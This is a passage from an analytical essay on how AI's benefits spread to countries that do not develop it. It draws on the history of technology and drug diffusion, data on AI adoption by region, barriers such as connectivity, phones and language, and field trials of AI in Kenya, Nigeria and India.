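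The same paper also found that, within a typical technology, countries converged by about 4% a year, which would halve a gap in roughly 17 years. Convergence was three times faster for technologies developed since 1925. This is compatible with the widening gap that Comin and Mestieri found, because they compared the levels that countries settle at in the long run. A country that adopts a technology late can quickly approach a level that is still well below the leader's.

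### How well the record fits AI

The most encouraging figures in the table are for mobile networks, where developing countries seem to have overtaken rich ones. Fink and colleagues call this leapfrogging, since these countries skipped much of the work of laying telephone lines. But the data for 2G, 3G and 4G count everyone who lives within range of a network, whether or not they have or can afford a phone that can use it. The estimates also rest on few countries, with only 23 of 110 usable for 2G.

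The internet is a better guide to AI, because the data measure use and people get most AI services through it. The internet took about six years to arrive, less than almost any earlier technology, but average intensity was only 44%. If AI repeats that pattern, nearly every country will have it within a few years, but many will get less than half as much out of it as their incomes would suggest.

AI could spread faster than these technologies did because much of what it needs is already in place. The internet required cables and computers, but people can use a chatbot on a phone they may already own. Fink and colleagues report that the United States accounted for more than 70% of traffic to generative AI services at launch and about 25% a month later. No technology in their historical data spread nearly as fast.

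The standard model also assumes that a country that got its first tractors 30 years late will go on using 30-year-old designs. This assumption suits machines better than software. An online service gives a new user in Lusaka the latest version on the first day, if the company offers it there. But unlike a tractor, the service stops working if its maker leaves the country.

Even a technology that costs nothing to copy can be expensive to use well. In *International Technology Diffusion*, a review of the evidence, Keller (2004) stresses that much practical knowledge is tacit, meaning that people cannot fully write it down and so pass it on by working alongside others. Keller cites an estimate that transferring technology from multinational companies to their own subsidiaries, which had every reason to cooperate, made up almost 20% of the cost of the projects studied.

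AI may be easier to learn than earlier technologies, because none of them could answer questions about how to use them. A mechanic who has never seen a particular pump can photograph it and ask what is wrong. That would help poorer countries use technology more intensively, which is where they have lagged most. But AI won't supply the spare part, and businesses often have to reorganise their work before a new tool makes them more productive. The history of the internet suggests that access to AI will spread much faster than the gains in productivity.

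### What one country's research adds to output elsewhere

Adoption lags measure how long technologies take to reach other countries, but not how much richer those countries become. Economists have tried to estimate those gains from research spending, and their results are the best historical evidence for the offset. A handful of rich countries did nearly all of the world's research, and according to Keller, foreign technology accounts for 90% or more of productivity growth in most countries.

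Coe, Helpman and Hoffmaister (1997), in *North-South R&D Spillovers*, studied 77 developing countries that did little or no research of their own. They concluded that these countries gained substantially from research in 22 industrial countries between 1971 and 1990, and they propose that the gains came through trade. For example, a textile factory in Kenya that imports a German loom benefits from German engineering without repeating the research, and its managers may also learn from the seller.

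*R&D Spillovers and Global Growth* (Bayoumi, Coe and Helpman, 1996) uses these estimates in a model of the world economy, where a developing country's productivity depends on its trading partners' accumulated research. The effect is stronger the more the country imports. If its imports of manufactures equal 30% of GDP, a 10% rise in its partners' accumulated research raises its productivity by a little under 2%.

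They then simulated a permanent increase in American research spending of 0.5% of GDP, a rise of about a quarter. After 80 years, American output was about 9% higher than it would otherwise have been. Output was more than 4% higher in developing countries and more than 3% higher in other industrial countries, although none of them had paid for the research.

Consumption, a better guide to welfare than output, grew more evenly across countries. It rose by 7% in the United States, less than output did, because the country had to sell its extra goods abroad at lower prices, which benefited foreign buyers. The same could happen if AI makes American software and services much cheaper, although a company with few competitors could keep its prices up.

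Bayoumi and colleagues call their results "illustrative rather than definitive", and the evidence that knowledge spreads through trade is weaker than it first looked. Keller had earlier repeated the analysis of industrial countries with randomly assigned trading partners, and the results fitted the data about as well as those using real trade patterns, so those data cannot show that imports carried the knowledge. Later studies that looked only at machinery imports, or that allowed knowledge to pass through a third country, did better than the random version. Falvey, Foster and Greenaway (2002), in *North-South Trade, Knowledge Spillovers and Growth*, describe the findings on international spillovers as mixed and the question of how to measure spillovers as contentious.

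This criticism challenges the account of how the knowledge travelled more than the claim that it did. Studies that don't rely on trade data also find large effects. Aslam, Coelli and colleagues (2018), in a chapter of the International Monetary Fund's *World Economic Outlook*, used patents, which list the earlier inventions they build on. They found that knowledge from the leading countries explained about 40% of productivity growth in the average industry in emerging economies between 2004 and 2014. *Globalization Helps Spread Knowledge and Technology Across Borders* (Aslam, Eugster and colleagues, 2018), a summary of the work, puts the effect at about 0.7 percentage points of growth a year. Patents are most common in manufacturing, so the figure may not hold for services, where much of AI's early use has been.

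Both Keller and the IMF economists find that a country needs educated workers and some research of its own to make good use of foreign ideas. In *Geographic Localization of International Technology Diffusion*, Keller (2000) also found that countries 10% further from a major source of technology had 0.15% lower productivity, although this effect was weakening. South Korea and China, which invested in education and research, were once mainly users of foreign technology and now rank among the leading innovators in several industries.

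These results give a rough estimate of *b*, the developer country's share of the benefit. We assume, as before, that the same percentage rise in income or consumption is worth as much to a poor person as to a rich one. In the simulation by Bayoumi and colleagues, consumption rises by 7% for Americans, who are about 4% of the world's people, and by roughly 4% for everyone else, so the United States gets about 7% of the benefit. If AI instead raises incomes in proportion to how intensively people use it, and intensity of use in developing countries is 44% of that in rich ones, the American share is about 8%.

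Both figures are close to twice the American share of the loss, *r*, which was about 4%. With the curves from the earlier example, a country with those shares would push AI development to between 6.3 and 6.7, while the best level for the world is 5. So history suggests that benefits spread widely enough to remove much, but not all, of the bias towards risk. The estimate leaves out the years people abroad spend waiting for those benefits. It also concerns average gains from technology, while the incentive depends on the gains from the next step in AI.

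### From a discovery to a patient abroad

Patients need no training to take a pill, but getting it to them takes many steps. Researchers first find a target in the body and a molecule that acts on it. They test the molecule in the laboratory and in animals, then in people, usually in three phases that grow from a few dozen volunteers to hundreds or thousands of patients. A regulator reviews the results and may approve the drug for sale in one country. To sell it elsewhere, the company must apply again, agree on a price and find a distributor. Then someone has to pay for it, and a clinic has to diagnose the patient and keep the drug in stock.

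Companies often choose to apply late for approval to sell new drugs in other countries, or not to apply at all. Cockburn, Lanjouw and Schankerman, in *Patents and the Global Diffusion of New Drugs*, traced the launches of 642 new drugs in 76 countries between 1983 and 2002. Companies launched drugs sooner in countries where they could earn more from them. Price regulation delayed launches, while longer and broader patents sped them up.

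These results fit a drug company's incentives. If it accepts a low price in one country, governments elsewhere may demand the same, so it may prefer to delay launching there. Without a patent, a local firm could undercut it with a copy as soon as it has paid to introduce the drug. The policies that make a medicine affordable in a poor country can therefore also delay its arrival.

Earlier technologies and medicines have often taken years to reach other countries. Gates Foundation staff estimated in 2016 that a drug was typically approved in sub-Saharan Africa four to seven years after a company first applied to a regulator, usually in a rich country. Approval makes a drug legal to sell but doesn't ensure that many patients can get it.

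The treatment of HIV shows how long the later steps can take. Doctors in rich countries began using combinations of three drugs in 1996, and deaths there soon fell sharply. But the drugs cost more than $10,000 per patient per year, and most people with HIV lived in Africa, where few could afford them. In February 2001 the Indian company Cipla offered a copy for about $350 per patient per year. It could do so because India then granted patents only on ways of making medicines, not on the medicines themselves.

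Even at that price, poor countries needed money and clinics. The Global Fund, which finances treatment for AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria internationally, started work in 2002, and the United States announced its own large programme, PEPFAR, in 2003. At the end of 2003, only about 400,000 people in low- and middle-income countries were on treatment, while AIDS was killing roughly two million people a year. By 2024, according to the UN's AIDS agency, 31.6 million people worldwide were on treatment, about 77% of everyone with HIV. The benefit eventually spread widely, but millions of people died before they could get drugs that already existed.

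HIV also complicates the finding about patents. Patents may have brought many drugs to market sooner, but a country without them supplied the copies that made mass HIV treatment possible. A patented drug can be launched in a country and sold in its capital for years while nearly everyone who needs it goes without. Still, Cipla could copy the HIV drugs only because companies had developed them for patients in rich countries who could pay for them.

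Covid-19 vaccines crossed borders far more quickly. Britain gave its first dose outside a trial on 8 December 2020, and COVAX, the international vaccine-sharing scheme, made its first delivery to Ghana 11 weeks later, on 24 February 2021. The adoption lag was very short, but coverage was unequal. By the end of 2021, about three quarters of people in high-income countries had received at least one dose, compared with roughly one in ten in low-income countries.

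Rich governments had bought much of the early supply of COVID-19 vaccines in advance. India, home to COVAX's main supplier, then held back exports in the spring of 2021 to fight its own outbreak. When more doses reached Africa, many health services lacked the staff to give them quickly, and many people no longer saw a need for vaccination. An offset would matter most in a global emergency, and in this one governments served their own citizens first.

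Lenacapavir, an injection that prevents HIV infection for six months at a time, is a more encouraging case. In a trial in South Africa and Uganda, none of the 2,134 young women who received it caught the virus. The United States approved it for prevention on 18 June 2025, and the first supplies reached Eswatini and Zambia five months later, in November.

This speed took deliberate effort. The manufacturer, Gilead, had licensed six companies to make cheap versions for 120 countries before any regulator had approved the drug for preventing HIV, and donors had promised to buy early doses. The American list price is about $28,000 a year, while generic makers agreed to charge about $40 from 2027. Donors first planned to reach up to two million people over three years, which is modest for a drug that people must keep taking, when about 1.3 million catch HIV every year. The licences also left out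 Brazil, Argentina, Mexico and Peru, although people in all four had taken part in trials.

Across the three cases, the delay before the first doses arrived fell from years to months. Supply, money and clinics then determined how many people benefited. The lenacapavir case suggests that rich countries and companies can shorten both the wait for first doses and the wait for wider access if they plan for it, but a plan that relies on donors can continue only while they fund it.

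### The steps AI shortens

Rentosertib, a treatment for a disease that scars the lungs, is among the drugs found with AI that are furthest along in development. Insilico Medicine used AI to find both the biological target and the molecule, and says it had a candidate for formal safety testing after about 18 months. Getting to that point often takes several years.

The later steps have taken much longer. Trials of rentosertib in people began around the end of 2021. On 9 September 2026, Insilico dosed the first patient in the Phase 3 trial, the large test that usually comes before approval. The company calls it the first Phase 3 trial of a drug from generative AI. The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if all goes well. Human testing and review would then have taken about eight years, several times as long as the AI-assisted search that produced the drug.

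Faster computers can't do much to shorten trials of drugs for slow diseases, because doctors have to watch patients for long enough to see whether the drug slows the disease. AI can help choose patients, spot side effects in the data and write applications to dozens of regulators. Better molecules might also fail less often, which would save more time than faster paperwork. But unless regulators come to trust simulations in place of patients, new drugs will still need trials that last for years.

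Faster discovery alone also doesn't narrow the gap between countries. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a drug takes 5 years to discover, 8 years to test and approve, and 7 more to reach most patients in Nigeria. If AI cuts discovery to 2 years, Americans get the drug after 10 years instead of 13, and Nigerians after 17 instead of 20. Those three years could save a great many lives in Nigeria if the drug treats a common fatal disease, but Nigerians still wait seven years longer than Americans.

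AI might shorten that last stage too, for example by helping nurses diagnose patients where there are no doctors, or helping health ministries predict which clinics will run short. These uses don't require a new discovery, and some would work with medicines that have existed for decades. But someone would still have to buy the drugs, deliver them to clinics and pay the nurses.

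## Who uses AI, and which models they can reach

Microsoft estimates that about 19% of the world's working-age people used generative AI in the second quarter of 2026. The share was 28.8% in the Global North, roughly the rich countries, and 16.2% in the Global South. The gap in how much people use AI is probably much wider. Most people who don't use it face ordinary obstacles, such as having no internet connection, phones that cost too much, or a language that the models handle badly. In most countries, people who are online can use a model that is only months behind the best. Developers and governments also withhold some systems, mainly from rival countries.

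### Counting the users

The first three rows of this table come from Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). The last row comes from 凤凰网's *微软报告* (2026), a Chinese news report on Microsoft's September update.

| Period | World | North | South | Gap in points | North ÷ South |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 15.1% | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 16.3% | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
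| First quarter of 2026 | 17.8% | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 18.8% | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

Neither the United States nor China is near the top of Microsoft's ranking of AI adoption. In early 2026 the United Arab Emirates led with 70.1%, followed by Singapore with 63.4% and Norway with 48.6%. The United States was 21st in the second quarter, at 33.0%. South Korea was 12th by then, at 40.6%, as Nam (2026) reported in *S. Korea ranks 12th in global AI adoption*. China's share rose from 8% to about 20% in the months after the Chinese company DeepSeek launched a free chatbot in January 2025.

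On these figures, the United States has about 4% of the world's people and about 7% of its AI users. That is close to the 7% to 8% share of the benefit suggested by the history of earlier technologies. But the American share of users equals the American share of the benefit only if every user gains the same amount, and a programmer who works with AI all day surely gains more than someone who asks it for a recipe once a month.

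*Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang et al., 2025) explains how Microsoft estimates AI use in each country. The company first calculates what share of Windows users who let it collect usage data visit any of 19 AI services, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek. It multiplies that by the share of the population with a computer or tablet. It then scales the result up for phones, using the country's ratio of mobile to desktop web traffic, and subtracts an allowance for people who use both.

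The method works best where most people have a computer. Few people in Malawi do, and those who do are more likely than their neighbours to be students or office workers. The method assumes that people who have only a phone adopt AI in much the same way as people with computers. Misra and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is difficult to check.

Two of Misra and colleagues' adjustments also raise the figures for the poorest countries. The formula treats the country with the fewest computers as if 10% of its working-age people had one. If 30% of Windows users there use AI and the scaling factor for phones is 2, the estimate comes to about 9%, even when hardly anyone owns a computer. Where there was too little data, they used a regional average, so Burundi, Ethiopia and Eritrea all get 6.37%. In Burundi, that would implausibly mean that 55% of internet users use AI, compared with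 46% in Norway.

The data for Russia, Iran and parts of China are also thin. Most of these distortions stay the same from one quarter to the next, so Microsoft's figures are a better guide to change over time than to levels of use. The true gap between North and South is probably wider than the table shows.

### A wider gap, or the same one

The gap in AI adoption between the North and the South has widened in percentage points, but the ratio between their adoption rates has hardly changed. Microsoft describes the divide as widening, and reported in May 2026 that adoption was growing more than twice as fast in the North, by 2.8 percentage points against 1.3 in the South. Relative to starting rates of 24.7% and 14.1%, those gains are 11% and 9%. In the following quarter, the South grew slightly faster in relative terms, by about 5.2% against 4.7%.

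The gap in percentage points shows how many people are missing out. For every 100 working-age people, the North had about 10 more users than the South in early 2025 and about 13 more in mid-2026. The ratio is a better guide to whether the South is on a slower path, because adoption usually follows an S-shaped curve. A group that starts later is still on the flatter early part of the curve while the leaders are on the steep part, so the gap in points widens for a while even if the followers are on course to reach the same level.

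Comparisons of growth in AI use depend on the measure. In Laos, the share of people using AI grew by 31% between early 2025 and early 2026, compared with 19% in the United States. But Laos started at about 6%, so its share rose by less than 2 percentage points, while the US share rose by 5.

If AI use in the South kept rising by as many percentage points a year as it has recently, it would reach the North's current level in four to five years. If it kept growing at the same percentage rate, it would take about three. Either would be quick compared with earlier technologies, but would leave the South several years behind the North in using a technology that changes every few months.

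Other sources disagree about the trend. Anthropic's *Economic Index* report of January 2026, which tracks use of its Claude models by country, found no sign that countries with low use were catching up or that those with high use were pulling away. OpenAI's study *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji and colleagues, 2025) found relatively fast growth in low- and middle-income countries. OpenAI put growth in the poorest countries at more than four times the rate in the richest by May 2025. That is encouraging, but use can double and still be very low, as when a country goes from 1% to 2%.

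### Having tried AI and using it a lot

Microsoft's series counts users but doesn't measure how heavily they use AI, though web traffic gives a rough idea. According to the World Bank's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* data page, high-income countries had nearly 50 times as many ChatGPT visits per internet user in May 2025 as low-income countries, 8 times as many as lower-middle-income countries and 3 times as many as upper-middle-income countries. If people who are offline were included, the gap per person between the richest and poorest groups would be well over 100 to 1.

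Most of that gap exists because a much smaller share of internet users in poor countries use ChatGPT at all. Liu, Huang and Wang (2025), in *Who on Earth Is Using Generative AI?*, estimate that 24% of internet users in high-income countries use it, compared with 0.7% in low-income countries, a ratio of about 34 to 1. If visits per internet user differ by a factor of nearly 50, the average ChatGPT user in a rich country makes about one and a half times as many visits as the average user in a poor one, though a visit could be a single question or several hours of work.

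Misra and colleagues reach a much more hopeful conclusion about people who are online. In the 15 economies with the lowest internet access among those they could estimate separately, 23% of connected people used AI, compared with 20% in the other economies. In Zambia, 12% of the whole population used AI, compared with 34% of people online. In Pakistan, the shares were 10% and 33%. They conclude that demand for AI already exists and that the main barrier is access.

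Part of the conflict comes from the choice of countries. Pakistan and Zambia are poor, but the World Bank's low-income group is poorer still, and Misra and colleagues had to use regional averages for most of the countries in it. The methods also err in opposite directions. Misra and colleagues extrapolate from computer owners to phone users, which probably gives too high a figure. Liu and colleagues' estimate covers only ChatGPT and relies on web traffic, so it can miss people who use another company's chatbot or an app. The true figure for the poorest countries is probably between the two estimates, and surveys in those countries would be needed to find it.

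Anthropic's usage index divides a country's share of Claude use by its share of the world's working-age people, so a score of 1 means average use. In September 2025, Singapore scored 4.6 and Canada 2.9, while Indonesia scored 0.36, India 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2. Use per working-age person was therefore more than ten times higher in Canada than in India, although India ranked second in the world in total use because of its large population. Claude is popular with programmers, so its usage is a poor proxy for AI use in general but a fairly good one for AI use in demanding professional work.

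The World Bank's *From predictions to practice* uses Anthropic's data to show that tasks typical of IT workers make up 48% of Claude use in middle-income countries, and teaching tasks another 24%. Use in high-income countries is spread more widely across professions. AI may well raise the productivity of a software firm in Bangalore long before it helps a shop or farm two hours away. The Bank left out low-income countries because it had too few observations.

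People outside rich countries already make up a large part of the AI market. Middle-income countries, led by Brazil, India, Indonesia and Vietnam, produced more than 40% of ChatGPT's traffic in mid-2025, according to the World Bank's *Strengthening AI Foundations* (2025). That is still below their share of the world's population, which is about three quarters.

Many of the heaviest AI users are neither American nor poor, which matters for the offset claim. People in Norway and Singapore are also outsiders, and by Microsoft's count they use AI more widely than Americans do. Their use lowers the developer country's share of the benefit, *b*, and so reduces the bias towards risk. But it does nothing for people in Chad, who would face the same risk of dying in a global catastrophe. The more unequally outsiders share the benefit, the less accurately their average gain reflects what any one person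 gains.

### Connections, phones and electricity

Income predicts AI use well. Misra and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.83 between GDP per head and the share of people using AI, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly. There are large exceptions. Jordan, with GDP of about $4,500 per head, had almost the same share of users in 2025 as the United States, while Japan, with about $34,000, had only 17%. *What does Anthropic's Latest Economic Index Data Really tell us?* (2026) disputes Anthropic's statement that GDP per head explains the differences between countries well. Income also affects AI use partly through the things it pays for, some of which governments can provide before incomes rise.

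Microsoft's figures for early 2026 set AI use beside three things that people usually need first.

| Share of people with | North | South | North ÷ South |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 98.1% | 88.9% | 1.10 |
| Internet use | 90.1% | 65.7% | 1.37 |
| Basic digital skills | 70.1% | 48.2% | 1.45 |
| AI use | 27.5% | 15.4% | 1.79 |

If people in the South were online at the North's rate, and new internet users took up AI as readily as existing ones, AI use there would rise from 15.4% to about 21%. That would close nearly half the gap with the North. This estimate is probably optimistic, because people still offline tend to be poorer, older and more rural than those who went online first. Misra and colleagues also warn that new users may have weaker digital skills.

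Two billion people were still offline in 2026, according to the ITU (2026), the UN's agency for digital technologies. Internet use was 93% in high-income countries and 32% in low-income ones. Yet 97% of the world's people live within range of at least a 3G mobile signal, which is enough for a text chatbot. So about 1.7 billion people, or about a fifth of humanity, could get a signal but don't use the internet, and building more masts would make little difference to most of those offline.

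Price is one reason people in poorer countries use AI less. A basic mobile data plan costs 1.2% of average income in the median country but 6.1% in the median least developed country, about three times the 2% target that international agencies use. The average mobile broadband subscription carries 3.4 gigabytes a month in low-income countries and 20 in high-income ones. The lower figure is plenty for typed questions but not enough for long video calls with an AI tutor.

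AI itself can also be expensive. A $20 monthly subscription would take about 40% of average income in Malawi, where GDP per head is around $600. Most people there would have to rely on free versions, which usually have a weaker model or a daily limit. The price of subscriptions helps explain why DeepSeek spread in Africa, where Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) estimates that its use was two to four times as high as in other regions. DeepSeek was free and needed no credit card, and Chinese companies such as Huawei promoted it through partnerships with telecom firms.

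The ITU reports that only 57% of people aged 10 and over in low-income countries own a mobile phone of any kind. Many of those phones can't run modern apps.

AI is making this problem worse, because its data centres need large amounts of the memory that also goes into phones and laptops, which raises the price of memory and therefore of cheap phones. People can keep an old phone for longer or buy a used one, but a family that can't replace a broken phone loses mobile money and messages from relatives as well as AI. These losses also affect people who never wanted to use AI, and they count against the benefits that AI spreads across borders.

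Electricity is a smaller obstacle overall, since nearly nine in ten people in the South have it. But a connection doesn't guarantee power all day, and a clinic that loses power every afternoon can't depend on an online service to read its scans. The World Bank's *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026) lists electricity, connectivity, skills and the quality of institutions as the gaps that governments have to close. The Bank thinks that if they do so quickly, AI could deliver in a decade the progress that might otherwise take a century.

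### Language

Companies train language models mostly on text from the internet, where a few languages dominate. A model trained on little Chichewa or Lao text makes more mistakes in those languages and may misinterpret the user. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* found lower AI use in countries such as Malawi and Laos, where most people speak languages with little digital text, even after adjusting for income and internet access.

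The evidence for Malawi is weaker than it looks because its figure in Misra and colleagues' data, 8.9%, is a regional average also used for Angola, Mozambique and Madagascar. Laos is a better example because it has its own estimate, about 6%. The finding is plausible in any case, but it can't show how much use would rise if models worked well in every language.

AI use in South Korea grew as models got better at Korean. On a benchmark drawn from the country's university entrance exam, GPT-3.5, then OpenAI's best free model, scored 16. GPT-4o scored 75, and GPT-5 scored 100 in 2025. The share of Koreans using AI rose from 26% in the first half of 2025 to 41% a year later. Better Korean can't explain the whole increase, because the government was also promoting AI and a craze for AI pictures in the style of the animation company Studio Ghibli brought in millions of new users. Models improved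 similarly in Japanese, but AI use in Japan rose less.

Korean and Japanese are also easy cases. Tens of millions of well-off people speak them, which gives companies a commercial reason to improve their models in these languages, and there is plenty of text to train on. Neither is true of Chichewa. But models have improved in many languages at once. A common test now covers 14 of them, including Swahili and Yoruba. Microsoft credits better support for local languages with part of the recent growth in AI use across Asia.

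A voice assistant that worked well in local languages would most help people who can't read, because they get little from a text chatbot in any language. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* recommends what it calls small AI, meaning cheap tools for one task, adapted to local languages and needs. A tool that identifies crop diseases from a photo and answers in Hausa doesn't require a frontier model. But someone has to collect the data and build the tool, and the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* stresses that importing tools made for other places is not enough.

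### How far behind the free models are

A person who gets online can usually choose between closed models, which run only on computers that the developer controls or approves, and open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. A developer can cut off a customer's access to a closed model at any time, but can't recall an open-weight model once people have copied it.

Open-weight models are not far behind the frontier. According to Microsoft, DeepSeek released one in 2025 that could compete with the top American systems. In its diffusion report that year, Microsoft estimated that China was less than six months behind the United States. That estimate is only a rough guide to how far open-weight models lag, since some Chinese models are closed.

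The leading companies also have stronger models that they haven't released, so the gap to the true frontier is larger. Benchmark scores can also overstate a model's ability if its developer focused on the tests. Still, a lag of a few months is much shorter than the years that medicines took to reach poor countries, and the difference hardly matters for homework or a letter to the tax office.

Open-weight models are free to download, but running a large one takes expensive hardware. Many of the largest have around a trillion parameters. Even stored compactly, at half a byte per parameter, they take up about 500 gigabytes, while a cheap phone has perhaps 4 gigabytes of working memory. Holding such a model takes a server with about eight data-centre chips, and the server costs as much as a house. A university in Nairobi could buy one, but that wouldn't be enough to serve a whole country.

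Most people don't need to run an open-weight model themselves, because any company with enough chips can host it and sell access over the internet. Several companies can offer the same model, and competition between them keeps the price down. However, Microsoft's 2025 report put 86% of the world's data-centre capacity in the United States and China, so an African start-up that builds on a Chinese open-weight model may still depend on an American cloud company to run it. Some smaller open-weight models avoid this problem because they can run on an ordinary laptop, but they are further behind the frontier.

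### Who may not use the best models

The main American AI companies don't offer their services in China, Russia, Iran or a few other countries, in some cases because of sanctions and in others by choice. In September 2025 Anthropic extended its ban to companies anywhere whose majority owners are from such countries. China's government also blocks many foreign services.

DeepSeek has much of the chatbot market in the countries that American companies exclude. Microsoft estimates its 2025 share at 89% in China, 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia. Apart from China, which is itself a developer country, the excluded countries have only a few per cent of the world's people. Most people outside the developer countries, including nearly everyone in Africa, Latin America and South Asia, live where American companies will accept them as customers if they can pay.

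Some developers offer their strongest models first, or only, to chosen partners. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, which is unusually good at finding security flaws, to selected companies and software maintainers. It did not release the model to the public because attackers could use the same skill. Outsiders still benefit when a partner fixes a flaw in widely used software. A bank in Dhaka, for example, gets the same fix as everyone else, but it can't use the model to check software it wrote itself.

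Withholding a dangerous model also protects outsiders, so not every restriction is a loss to them. The bank in Dhaka is safer if criminals don't have the model either. Its net gain depends on how quickly the repairs arrive and how long an open-weight model takes to match the one Anthropic held back.

Governments also limit access, and the American limits focus on chips. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped how many advanced AI chips most countries could buy, including friendly ones such as Poland and Switzerland. The Trump administration withdrew it in May 2025, days before companies had to comply, so most people outside the United States never felt its effects.

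US controls on chip exports to China, which date from 2022, remain but have loosened. In January 2026 the Commerce Department said it would review sales of Nvidia's H200, a powerful previous-generation chip, case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them, as before. Nvidia's newest chips stayed off limits. The controls indirectly affect other countries, because Chinese companies such as DeepSeek make some of the leading open-weight models. With fewer chips, these companies have less capacity to train new models or serve users in Africa and Asia.

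China could restrict exports as well. If its government stopped companies from releasing new open-weight models, the ones people had already downloaded would keep working but gradually fall behind. People outside China who wanted an up-to-date open-weight model would then need an American or European one.

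## What other countries gain after profits and lost export work

People outside the countries that develop AI have gained less from it than users' enthusiasm suggests. In field trials in poorer countries, AI tutoring raised test scores, but AI advice did not detectably raise the average small firm's profits or help more patients recover. Users probably keep most of whatever value they get from AI, because competition has made it cheap. Lost export income threatens these gains more than AI companies' profits do, since countries such as the Philippines and India sell the kind of office work that AI can increasingly do.

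### Field trials in poorer countries

The best evidence comes from randomised trials, in which a lottery decides who gets a tool and researchers compare the winners with everyone else.

| Trial | Model | Participants | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business advice, Kenya, 2023 | GPT-4 | 640 business owners | No clear average effect on revenue or profit |
| English tutoring, Nigeria, 2024 | GPT-4, through Microsoft Copilot | 1,328 students, of whom 759 took the final test | Scores rose by 0.31 standard deviations |
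| Support for clinicians, Kenya, 2025 | GPT-4o | 9,691 patients, 103 clinicians | Better notes, but no significant fall in treatment failures |
| Monsoon forecasts, India | An earlier forecast, not the AI models India used in 2025 | 250 villages | Farmers changed what and how much they planted |

The Kenyan business trial measured money directly. Its researchers describe the set-up in *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East). From May to November 2023, half of the owners could ask a GPT-4 adviser any business question over WhatsApp, while the other half got an online training guide. Four in five owners had never used generative AI.

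The full study, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, could not rule out an average effect of zero. Businesses that had been doing badly did nearly 10% worse because of the AI adviser, while those that had been doing well may have gained over 15%. The two groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, but they acted on different parts of it. For example, a struggling shop that is advised to cut prices and find a cheaper supplier may end up poorer if it only cuts prices.

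The tutoring trial went much better. De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues (2025), in *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, studied 15-year-olds at nine state schools in Benin City, Nigeria. Pairs of students shared a computer and worked through English lessons with the chatbot in twelve 90-minute sessions, with a teacher in the room. The gain of 0.31 standard deviations would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 62nd. Scores in English alone rose by 0.24 standard deviations, and scores on the school's own exam, which covered the whole year, rose by 0.21.

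De Simone and colleagues equate this to between one and a half and two years of ordinary schooling, which also shows how little students learn in an ordinary year there. However, the comparison group got no extra lessons, so some of the effect might have come from the up to 18 hours of supervised English practice rather than from the chatbot. Also, only 64% of the students offered tutoring and 50% of the others took the final test. De Simone and colleagues still found a gain after allowing for this, but it fell to 0.16 when they left out the largest school.

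Other tutoring studies that De Simone and colleagues cite had mixed results. In Ghana, students who used an AI maths tutor on a phone for an hour a week gained 0.36 standard deviations. In Türkiye, a chatbot helped students with their maths but could harm their later learning if they relied on it too heavily. A version with prompts designed to prevent this did better.

### Better notes, but not clearly healthier patients

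The trials in health care have been more disappointing. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in and around Nairobi, relies on clinical officers, who have three years of academic training instead of a medical degree. Its AI Consult tool uses GPT-4o to check the officer's notes in the background and shows a green, yellow or red signal. After a red signal, the officer must read a warning before continuing.

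Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared visits with and without the tool, 39,849 in total. Several of the researchers work for Penda or OpenAI. Doctors who reviewed the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

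Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) then ran a randomised trial at 16 Penda clinics, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% of the others. After they adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimate favoured the AI, but it ranged from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, though a small one is possible.

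Even a small benefit could be worth having, because the AI cost only four cents per patient and spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient. One clinician told Michigan Public (2026) that she would have sent a child home if the tool had not prompted her to refer him to a specialist, who confirmed the diagnosis. Such cases can matter a great deal to a family and still be too rare to show up in a trial of this size. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that detecting modest differences in deaths and hospital stays would take more than 100,000 patients.

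A study in Kano, Nigeria, gives a reason to distrust results based on written records. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), health workers at two private clinics wrote a care plan for each of 660 visits, then revised it after feedback from a language model. The workers changed their prescriptions in 54% of cases and said the feedback helped. Academic doctors who later read the notes preferred the revised plans.

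But doctors who had examined the same patients saw little or no improvement. The AI led health workers to skip malaria tests that would have been negative, but also to order unnecessary tests for anaemia and urinary infections, without helping them find more of the patients who had these conditions. Language models are good at making notes complete and coherent, so a reviewer who has only the notes may overrate them.

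Better models won't necessarily solve this. In the Kenyan trial, experts judged about 92% of a sample of red warnings to be mostly or entirely safe and appropriate, yet clinicians fully followed fewer than a fifth of them. In Kano, health workers followed about a third of the AI's suggestions and were only slightly better than chance at picking the helpful ones. A model that knew more medicine might give fewer bad suggestions, but it would still depend on what the health worker noticed and wrote down.

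### Monsoon forecasts for 38 million farmers

India's monsoon forecasts come much closer to what optimists hope for. Farmers who sow too early can lose their seed if the rains stop, and those who wait too long lose part of the season. In 2025 the agriculture ministry texted 38 million farmers the chances that lasting rain would start in their area by certain dates. The forecasts combined Google's NeuralGCM, a European model called AIFS, and more than a century of Indian rainfall records, according to *Artificial Intelligence Is Helping Indian Farmers Adapt to Climate Change*, from the University of Chicago Institute for Climate and Sustainable Growth. Both models are open, and forecasters can run such models on a desktop computer instead of a supercomputer.

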